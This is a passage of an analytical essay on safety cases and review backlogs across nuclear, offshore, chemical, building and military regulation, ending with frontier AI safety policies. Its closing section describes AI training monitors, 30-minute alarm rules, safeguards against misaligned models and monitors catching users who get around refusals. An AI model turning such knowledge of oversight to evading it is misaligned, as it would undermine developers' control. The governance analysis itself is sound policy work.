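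The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board thought nobody had diagnosed the problem that ending annual approval was meant to solve. If updates were late because the submissions were poor, ending approval would not improve the submissions. The Board asked the department to investigate the causes first and keep the annual approvals in the meantime. It was also concerned about small changes that add up, and about interim justifications, some of which became permanent through the annual update. Without approval at that step, important changes might take effect without the department's agreement.

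The final rule of October 2020 dropped the approvals anyway. The Department of Energy argued that the annual reviews mostly repeated decisions it had already made on individual changes. In response to the concern about interim justifications, it pointed out that contractors still needed approval for anything that raised an unreviewed safety question. But it acknowledged that it had often approved such changes through the annual update, and promised to revise its guidance.

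The department's argument is reasonable for a facility where people apply the change test well. But the Board had found weaknesses in that work too, including procedures that set no training requirements for the staff who do the first screening, and contractors who took longer than the recommended hours or days to declare a suspected flaw. The reform also makes the backlog harder to measure. Annual updates no longer wait for approval, so they dropped out of the backlog count on the day the rule took effect, whether or not the analyses had improved.

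### The position in 2025 and 2026

Delays of several years continue at individual sites. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the contractor for a waste complex at Hanford, in Washington State, was 35 per cent of the way through revising documents that the Board had criticised in 2021. At Los Alamos, the department had approved a safety basis for a waste area, but the site postponed implementing it in February 2025 and planned to submit a different version in 2026. A facility in Nevada declared a possible flaw in its safety analysis in December 2024, after the Board raised concerns about lithium-ion batteries, and was still relying on a temporary measure in September 2025. The department does not give a total, so we can't tell from these cases whether the number of facilities affected has risen or fallen since 2007, when it was 31.

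The department finished its planned actions at Pantex in January 2024, and the Board closed the 2019 recommendation a year later, although it asked for a report on several remaining safety issues. In February 2025 the department approved an alternative method for maintaining the plant's safety analysis. The Board's staff began reviewing that method in 2023 and had not finished by September 2025.

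The 2020 recommendation remains open. The department had completed 11 of its 17 milestones before October 2024, then reported delays to three of the others. It has since paused revisions to its standards and directives while it responds to executive orders.

Outside scrutiny has weakened over the same period. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that the Board, which should have five members, fell to two in January 2025 and lost its quorum. GAO warned that the Board could fall to one member that October and then lose the power to issue recommendations or hold hearings. Much of what outsiders know about late safety documents at these sites comes from the Board, so fewer reports of late documents in the next few years would be weak evidence that the documents are on time.

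### A transition with a final date

Britain's offshore oil industry had a similar problem in 1993, when new safety case regulations covered installations that were already producing oil and gas. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, couldn't review every case at once. The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, and operators had until 30 November to submit a case for each existing installation. No installation could operate after 30 November 1995 unless the regulator had accepted its case. Operators met the first deadline, and the regulator had accepted a case for every installation by the second.

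Installations could legally operate for up to 30 months without an accepted safety case. This was still an approval lag, but it had a fixed end and a severe penalty for missing it. DOE's deadline of April 2003 applied to submission, and facilities kept running after it passed. The offshore regulator also had advantages over DOE, because it knew from the start roughly how many cases would arrive and received them in one wave. However, when a final date forces a regulator to either accept a mediocre case or shut down an oil platform, the regulator will be tempted to accept the case. Every installation passed in time, but that alone can't rule out that some mediocre cases were accepted.

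### Chemical sites in the queue

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the US Department of Homeland Security introduced in 2007, required high-risk chemical sites to submit security plans. The department sorted the sites into four tiers by risk, with tier 1 the highest, and gave priority to the higher tiers. Sites stayed open while they waited for approval.

The department used tiers to decide which plans to review first, but it still had too few reviewers. In 2013 GAO found about 3,120 plans in the queue and estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review them, not counting later inspections to check whether sites were following their plans. A terrorist could have attacked a site before anyone reviewed its plan, although many operators had presumably taken some precautions already.

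The department then worked much faster, with its specialists reviewing different parts of a plan at the same time instead of passing it from one to the next. By 2015 GAO estimated that the roughly 900 remaining plans would take nine to 12 months. In 2014 Congress had created a quicker route for tiers 3 and 4, in which a site could certify that it met a set list of measures. By 2017 only two of 2,496 eligible sites had used it, and most had little to gain because the normal queue was moving. Congress let the whole programme lapse in July 2023.

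### Tower blocks that nobody may start

In England, developers have had the opposite problem. Since October 2023, nobody has been allowed to start building a residential block at least 18 metres or seven storeys high until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design. Parliament created the regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to an extension.

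In mid-2025, decisions on new buildings were taking about 36 weeks, three times the statutory limit. If the regulator misses its deadline, a developer can ask the government to decide, but a missed deadline never counts as approval. The regulator complained that many applications failed to show how the design met building regulations, and developers said reviews were slow and inconsistent. Both may well have been right, since reviewers have to read a poor application again after sending it back. The government announced reforms in June 2025, including a central team for new buildings, and moved the regulator into a separate body in January 2026.

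A rule that stops work until it is approved prevents operation on outdated documents, but it can also cause harm. The queue delayed new homes and held up applications to remove dangerous cladding from existing blocks. Residents of those blocks remained exposed to the hazard while the regulator assessed whether the repairs were safe.

The two kinds of failure also create different pressure to fix them. An empty building site costs its owner money every week, and the owner complains to ministers. The Building Safety Regulator's delays led to a reform within two years of the new rules. A nuclear facility with an outdated analysis keeps operating, with a somewhat higher chance of an accident that will probably not happen this year. Auditors were examining DOE's late documents in 1981 and were still doing so in 2008. A company that pauses AI training faces the first kind of pressure, because expensive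 computers stand idle.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue with the time people or documents spend in it:

Items waiting = arrival rate × waiting time

If six safety cases arrive each month and each waits two months, 12 are waiting on average. This rule, known as Little's law, holds for long-run averages in any queue that isn't growing without limit, whatever order the reviewers choose. If waits triple while applications keep arriving at about the same rate, as they might for tower blocks, about three times as many projects will be waiting for approval.

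The time needed to clear an existing backlog can be estimated by dividing its size by the review rate. CFATS reviewers were finishing 30 to 40 plans a month in 2013. At that rate, 3,120 plans would take 78 to 104 months, or about six and a half to nearly nine years, which is close to GAO's estimate.

A hypothetical office receives six safety cases a month and finishes five. After a year, 12 cases are waiting, and the next one will wait 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. After two years, 24 are waiting, and a new case will wait 4.8 months. The office lacks only a sixth of the capacity it needs, but the wait grows for as long as the shortage lasts.

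The office then moves two of the six monthly cases to a lower tier that needs a quarter of the effort, so monthly demand falls to 4 + 2 × ¼ = 4.5 full cases. The reviewers can still handle five, so they can clear half a backlogged case a month and finish the 12 old cases in 24 months. If a third of the old cases also qualify for the lower tier, the backlog shrinks to the equivalent of nine full cases and takes 18 months to clear.

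The office could get the same result by raising its capacity from 5 to 6.5 cases a month, but that means training 30 per cent more reviewers in a field with few experts. It could also examine why it has so much to review. If 4.5 new cases arrive each month and a third of them come back once for a full second review, the office has six reviews to do a month. Better first drafts would then help as much as the lower tier. This is why the Board wanted DOE to find out what caused its repeated rounds of review before abolishing them.

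### Why a nearly full office is slow

An office with slightly more capacity than work can still have a long queue, because cases arrive unevenly. Three may come in one week and none in the next. Reviewers can't use a quiet week to start on cases that haven't arrived, and they have little spare capacity to catch up after a busy one.

A standard model assumes that cases arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that one team takes each case in turn. The average wait before a review starts is then:

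Wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the team's capacity that the work takes up. A team that can finish five cases in a 30-day month takes an average of six days per review.

| Cases arriving per month | Share of capacity used | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50% | 6 days |
| 4 | 80% | 24 days |
| 4.5 | 90% | 54 days |
| 4.75 | 95% | 114 days |
| 4.95 | 99% | 594 days |

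Raising reviewers' workload from 80 to 90 per cent of capacity adds a month to the wait. Raising it from 95 to 99 per cent adds 16 months, even though only one extra case arrives every five months. Reviewers need some idle time to keep the queue short, which a manager may mistake for overstaffing.

This also qualifies the 24-month estimate. After tiering, the imaginary office uses 90 per cent of its capacity. With arrivals as irregular as the model assumes, clearing the old backlog would still leave a smaller queue, averaging about eight cases (4.5 a month × 1.8 months). The queue would be shorter if arrivals were more even, for example if each site had its own month for submitting updates, and longer if every site had to submit on the same date.

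### What the remedies can cost

Tiering saves effort only if people put cases in the right tier. If one of the imaginary office's two light cases each month turns out to need a full review after all, demand rises to 5.5 cases and the backlog starts growing again. It is worse if nobody notices the mistake, because a dangerous activity then gets a quarter of the attention it needs. Under CFATS, sites supplied much of the information that determined their own tier. GAO estimated in 2015 that 44 per cent of sites with a toxic-release hazard had misreported the distance a release could travel. Random checks of the lowest tier would catch some of these errors but would use up some of the time saved.

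When approval is delegated, someone closer to the work signs off the document. This adds reviewers who know the facility and shortens the queue at headquarters, but it also gives the decision to people who may need the project to succeed. GAO made this criticism of DOE's programme offices, which approve safety documents and are also responsible for getting the work done. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after studying a DOE waste plant in 2008, noted that staff who acted as both owner and regulator spent less time on nuclear safety than its own staff would have, though it still judged the department's programme adequate if properly carried out. At Idaho, the delegated approvals stood only until new people reviewed them. An organisation that delegates approval therefore needs someone independent to reread a sample of the approved documents, including those nobody has complained about.

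Pre-approved limits reduce the number of cases that reviewers receive, but small changes can add up until the facility is no longer the one they approved. An operator may also stretch the limits. The contractor at Pantex, for example, had in effect given itself a three-day allowance that the rule did not contain. Limits work best when the operator can measure them easily, like 30 curies of caesium, and when they expire after a set time or number of changes, so that someone has to review the whole facility again.

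## Accident inquiries and studies of whether safety cases work

Clearing a backlog of safety cases is worthwhile only if safety cases help prevent accidents. Much of the argument about whether they do goes back to two British disasters. The inquiry into the first recommended a safety case for every offshore oil installation. The inquiry into the second found that three organisations had spent nearly four years on an aircraft's safety case without dealing with the risk of the fire that destroyed the plane.

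### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening another pump failed, and the night shift, who didn't know the valve was missing, started the first pump. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded. The fire spread to high-pressure gas pipelines, and 167 people died.

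Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. SPE's *Process Safety*, a review written thirty years after the disaster, describes "catastrophic failures in the management and control of risk" on the platform. The platform had a permit system to tell each shift which equipment was out of use, but staff didn't follow it properly. It also lacked a systematic study of how a leak could grow into a disaster and whether people could survive long enough to escape.

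Since 1984 the law had required something like a safety case from the most hazardous chemical plants on land, but not from oil platforms. *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports that inspectors enforced one rigid set of rules on every offshore installation. Piper Alpha's fire walls did not survive the explosion there. Inspectors following the rules could check that a platform had fire walls, but they had less reason to ask whether the walls would withstand a blast.

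Cullen's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every installation write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The company would have to show that it managed safety adequately, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that people would have a refuge and a way off the installation. He wanted companies to do this work themselves because its main purpose was for each company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe.

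The inquiry is strong evidence that the old rules left a dangerous gap, but it couldn't show that safety cases would fill it, because Britain had not yet tried them offshore.

About a decade later, Cullen led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that Cullen found railway safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. Cullen thought a safety case could simply list the methods used to assess each risk and where to find the details. A senior railway inspector told him that hiring outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

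### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009) about the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Minutes after refuelling in the air, the aircraft caught fire and then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. Engineers had created this danger in stages, fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

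The Nimrod had been in service for more than 30 years before work on its safety case began. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, in which it had to decide how to handle the hazards BAE had left unresolved. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser.

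Haddon-Cave blamed all three in the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprints in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including the duct fire risk, which BAE had numbered H73. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

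The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge. The team didn't read BAE's reports carefully, signed off the work, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft every day didn't help write the safety case, and Haddon-Cave says very few of them knew it existed.

Dividing the work this way made it easy for each organisation to assume that another had done the checking. Haddon-Cave also found that many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, and the RAF had been flying the ageing aircraft harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a duct of the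 same kind burst on another Nimrod.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss. But BAE said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Better work would probably have drawn attention to the hazard, since BAE had already listed it and somebody only had to follow it up. It is harder to know whether the Ministry would then have paid for the repair in time, because it was cutting budgets throughout this period.

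The aircraft would have had the same dangerous duct if nobody had written a safety case. Haddon-Cave's more serious charge is that safety cases of this kind gave people a false sense of security. That is plausible, but one accident can't show how hard the Ministry would have looked for problems without the document. Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general, but an inquiry into one crash can't show how many others were this bad.

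### Shorter documents with a different purpose

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them much shorter. He thought many were long because consultants had to justify their invoices or wanted the document to impress by its size. These safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, so a reader could easily miss the serious ones.

He recommended one concise document for each type of aircraft, though he set no page limit. Staff would keep it up to date throughout the aircraft's life and support it with a single register of risks. It should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". People who flew and maintained the aircraft should have a major role in writing it.

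He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and change what their authors had to show. The Ministry's standard required a compelling argument "that a system is safe" for a particular use. Haddon-Cave proposed "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", or "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British law roughly means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The new wording should make an unfinished list of hazards harder to ignore, because nobody can confirm that a risk is under control before assessing it. However, an author who assumes the aircraft is safe could still write a complacent risk case.

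The new name didn't last. The Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry set up in 2010, still calls them "safety cases" in its manual, MAA's *MASSC*, though the manual has a chapter on the Nimrod and common pitfalls. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide for British nuclear inspectors, has an appendix on the Nimrod too.

Staff who write the case in-house would know the aircraft better than consultants who may never have seen it, but they would also be closer to the people who need it to fly. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case, which would be awkward if the regulator also had to judge whether the case was good enough.

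### Leveson's criticism and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, warned that asking anyone to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Engineers already try to build safe systems and usually believe that they have succeeded. In Leveson's view, safety specialists are useful because they look for ways the system could cause an accident, but a safety case gives them a conclusion to defend instead. She also objected that there was very little evidence that safety cases worked better than other methods.

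The bias could also affect regulators. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators who read a safety case will adopt the applicant's way of thinking instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, asked in reply why the people who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, says that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors approach them in the same way. This is useful testimony from someone who knows assessors, but it can't settle the matter, because an experienced assessor might see no difference between the systems if both produced the same bias.

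Other specialists share Leveson's concern about confirmation bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject objections based on a false picture of the method, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They respond to the lack of evidence by saying that most safety activities face the same unanswered questions about whether they work and are worth the cost. This is a fair defence against replacing safety cases with another untested method, but a weaker answer to a regulator deciding whether to add them to a company's existing safety activities.

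Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, published a list of common traps in safety cases in 2008, the year before Haddon-Cave's review. One was treating the document as the goal. Another was the "apologetic" safety case, whose author explains away a flaw because redesigning the system would cost too much. Kelly also pointed out that a safety case needs a skilled critic to challenge its assumptions as well as an author, and that the critic was too often missing.

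Critical review may matter more than the choice of method. An engineer can write a perfunctory list of hazards as easily as a perfunctory argument for safety. A safety case at least gives a critic reasoning to challenge, but this helps only if the organisation appoints a critic and lets the criticism change the decision. On the Nimrod, the organisation responsible for this review never read the reports.

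### What the offshore regulator measured

The largest early attempt to find out whether safety cases worked was *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE ran two studies from its own records and paid Aberdeen University to carry out three more. HSE had a stake in the results because the regulations were its own, so it let the university choose the companies and kept the answers anonymous.

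Thirteen safety cases contained enough numbers to compare the expected number of deaths a year before and after the improvements they promised. If 200 people work on a platform and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying there in a year, the expected number is 0.2. Across the 13 installations, the expected total fell from 4 to 1.19, or about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction, and the other ten together contributed only about half a death a year.

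The figures came from the companies' own models, not from counts of actual deaths, and the lower total assumed that the companies would complete all the planned work. HSE warned that other laws, commercial pressures and the industry's own reaction to Piper Alpha had probably contributed to the reduction. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* soon left out some of these caveats, describing the 70 per cent as a reduction already achieved "through the safety case regime".

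The industry had started well before the regulations existed. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* quotes the operators' trade association as expecting them to have spent £750 million on safety between the disaster and the end of 1990.

Aberdeen's surveys show how hard it is to separate the influence of the regulations from that of the Cullen report, which had recommended them. Of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other 12 credited the Cullen report. Managers broadly supported safety cases but complained about paperwork, and one objected to writing separate cases for installations with identical designs.

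The university also collected questionnaires, mostly at heliports, from 1,102 offshore workers. Of these, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of that confidence rested on a misunderstanding. The Nimrod accident also showed that people can feel safer even when the risks have not fallen.

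HSE's assessment records are better evidence because they link particular objections to particular changes. By March 1995, its assessors had raised 13 issues that a company had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent acceptance. Some companies installed new equipment or improved the fire protection on escape routes as a result. HSE accepted many of the 225 cases for existing installations only after companies had committed to major improvements. Outside review therefore seems to have improved at least some installations, though we can't tell from the records how many accidents this prevented.

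In the evaluation, HSE also looked at 13 early cases for installations still at the design stage and concluded that companies needed a better balance between detail and timeliness. A very detailed case may be finished only after the important design decisions have been made, when changing them is expensive.

The researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the industry between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion by the end of 1995, including repairs and other improvements to installations. HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, mostly from fewer small accidents, but at this early stage companies could quantify only small savings.

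### Why accident statistics can't settle it

*Offshore Safety Management Systems* notes that a few major disasters have pushed up the North Sea's fatality figures. A simple count of deaths before and after the regulations therefore depends heavily on whether a disaster happens to fall within the period, which makes it a less convincing alternative to modelling than it would seem.

Suppose a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happens on average once every 20 years, at random. The chance of getting through t years without one is:

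P(no disaster) = e^(−t/20)

For 20 years this gives e^(−1), so a country that introduced useless regulations would still have a 37 per cent chance of having no disaster in that time. The chance doesn't fall to 5 per cent until about 60 years have passed, and by then the industry would have changed greatly.

Small accidents happen often enough to count, but they may have different causes from disasters. Every British installation also came under the new rules within the same few years, so there was no similar group without safety cases to compare them with. When HSE later evaluated a 1996 rule on independent checks of safety-critical equipment, the researchers had to compare it with an imagined continuation of the old certificate system (*An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*).

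### Flaws in the arguments

Researchers can examine safety cases for flaws without waiting for an accident. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight looked for faulty reasoning in three industrial safety cases. They found a significant number of fallacies, with common themes, and sorted them into types that authors and reviewers could learn to recognise. The Nimrod team's reliance on 30 years of flying is an example of faulty reasoning, since the lack of a fatal fire so far didn't show that the duct was safe.

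Three documents are too few to show how common such mistakes are across industry. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so a system may still be safe even if its safety case is flawed. But the study shows that faulty reasoning can survive in real safety cases, which is a reason not to treat a finished document as proof that someone has thought the problem through.

NASA paid for broader reviews. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 uses of assurance cases, a wider term that also covers arguments about properties such as security, and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Their 2017 review, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, draws on more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It covers the benefits that supporters claim and the evidence for and against each. Reading the literature and interviewing practitioners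 is a good way to find out how safety cases might help, but people who have built careers on a method are likely to think well of it, and interviews can't establish how much it affects accident rates.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reliable measure of confidence in a safety case would make it much easier to decide how deep the analysis should go. The computer scientist Rushby (2017) illustrates the problem using DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. For some objectives, someone independent of the developer must do the checking.

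| Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A (most dangerous if it fails) | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Moving from level B to level C removes only seven objectives but cuts the independent checks from 21 to eight. This must save effort, but it presumably also reduces confidence in the software, and Rushby argues that we need some idea of how much.

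Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reviewer can be in a whole safety case. This is difficult because the result depends on how the claims are related and how the author divides the argument. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, and the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If they all depend on the same test equipment, they may well be all true or all false, and the chance could be close to 95 per cent. If the author splits the same argument into 20 claims and keeps 95 per cent for each, multiplying them gives about 36 per cent, although the system hasn't changed.

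In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals that used more sophisticated mathematics. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. The inventors had usually offered an example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also produce implausible ones. This doesn't rule out a better technique, but it's a good reason not to approve a hazardous activity on the basis of a calculation that gives 99 per cent confidence in its safety case.

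### The missing experiments

Graydon and Holloway also noted that people who propose these techniques don't usually test them with controlled experiments. Experiments on the reviewers of safety cases appear to be just as scarce, though they could answer some of the main questions in this debate. A researcher could plant known flaws in several safety cases and randomly assign reviewers either to judge whether each case is convincing or to look for ways the system could still cause an accident. If the reviewers looking for accidents found many more of the flaws, this would support Leveson's view.

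The same method could test Haddon-Cave's advice on length by giving one group of reviewers a 30-page safety case and another a 300-page version with the same planted flaws. Qualified reviewers are expensive, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones. But since both groups would face the same flaws, a large difference in how many they found would still be useful evidence about the effect of length.

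## Written rules for AI: which documents are due, and when

AI developers work under policies they wrote themselves, and under laws that mostly require them to publish such policies and follow them. None of the main American or European rules for frontier models requires a company to get an outsider's permission before training or releasing one. The rules differ a good deal in which document a company owes, what triggers it and who reads it.

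### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability and defines a High and a Critical threshold for each. The April 2025 version was apparently still the latest in early December 2026.

| Ability | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
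| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

If any of the three abilities reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company writes that standard itself, so it also decides when the halt can end.

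Whether a model gives "meaningful help" to a novice is a matter of judgement, unlike the amount of radioactive material, which a DOE contractor can measure in curies. OpenAI therefore begins with automated tests that have a preset warning score, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. This is a graded approach, with simpler tests for every covered model and more intensive ones for doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company needs tests it can repeat quickly because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

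If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence that these work, and assess the remaining risk. The result is close to a safety case. For a model that can help novices make a pathogen, staff might argue that the model refuses such requests, that monitors would catch people who get around the refusals, and that only vetted biologists can use a version without the refusals. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

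OpenAI doesn't repeat all this for each update. A new review is due when a change in how people can use a model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), means an existing report no longer reasonably applies. A smaller model derived from one already found to be below High normally needs no further safety measures. OpenAI itself decides whether a change requires a new review, much as a DOE contractor does, and has the same incentive to decide that nothing new is due.

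The framework's main gap is that it requires no document before training starts. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI chooses a checkpoint partway through at which to apply the framework. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

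The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but criticizes the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance. This criticism seems right, because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, and a company could honestly say they had done so whether the remaining chance of disaster was one per cent or one in a million.

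### The revision OpenAI promised

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would develop the framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment, but it gave no date. It planned the change partly because preliminary evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of the framework, the company had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

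The August post also sets requirements for training that the framework lacks. Monitoring must cover all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This rule applies whether or not a reviewer has time to read anything.

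OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training in September, while it was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, it said that its decisions at each stage, from training to public release, "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether review is required.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing. It also notes that each policy takes its own approach, and the policies differ widely on when a document is due.

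Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly calls for safety cases. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Once a model reaches one, the company must write a safety case showing that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. Since the third version, in September 2025, this has also applied to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

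This is approval in the strict sense, because deployment waits for the decision, although the people who decide work for Google. The approval doesn't cover the training run that produces the model. "Large-scale" is also hard to define. A company could give a model to 20 engineers, then 200, then 2,000, with no obvious day when the safety case was due.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development of more dangerous models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, so the company no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little if a less careful one takes the lead. But a pledge that depends on being well ahead is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure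 to cut corners.

The main document is now a risk report, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the overall risk from its models, including how their abilities, the likely threats and the safeguards fit together. The policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances, and the reviewers then see a version with few or no redactions. They can criticise the company's reasoning but can't veto a model.

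### A report tied to the calendar

Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report can fall due when the company is releasing nothing, and a model can come into use long before the next report. Suppose another company publishes risk reports on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September, and its staff start using a far more capable model on 10 January. The next report is due 111 days later. If models arrive at random times, the average wait is half the interval between reports:

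Average wait = interval ÷ 2

When reports come out every three to six months, a risk that arises between them goes unreported for an average of six weeks to three months. By the time readers learn of it, the company may have been running that risk for three months and may already be using the model to build its successor.

A fixed date also has advantages. The report covers models the company uses internally but never releases, which a release report would miss. The company has to look at its models together, which matters if one model monitors another and both share the same weakness. Authors are less likely to be finishing the report just before a launch, and reviewers know months ahead when it will arrive. Evenly spaced reports also spend less time waiting for review, as the arithmetic of queues showed.

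The main drawback of a calendar report is that nothing has to wait for it. When a report is due before release, someone has a chance to read it and refuse the release. A calendar report may cover decisions that are months old. A company can combine the two by reporting on everything at fixed intervals and writing a short supplement whenever a new model would change the conclusions. DOE similarly requires an annual update and separate approval for changes that raise an unreviewed safety question. The supplement has to come before the model goes into use, or it will also be too late to affect the decision.

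### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

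A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and justifies the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report straight away and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report must already contain the justification, which is the part most like a safety case, so only the supporting detail can be late.

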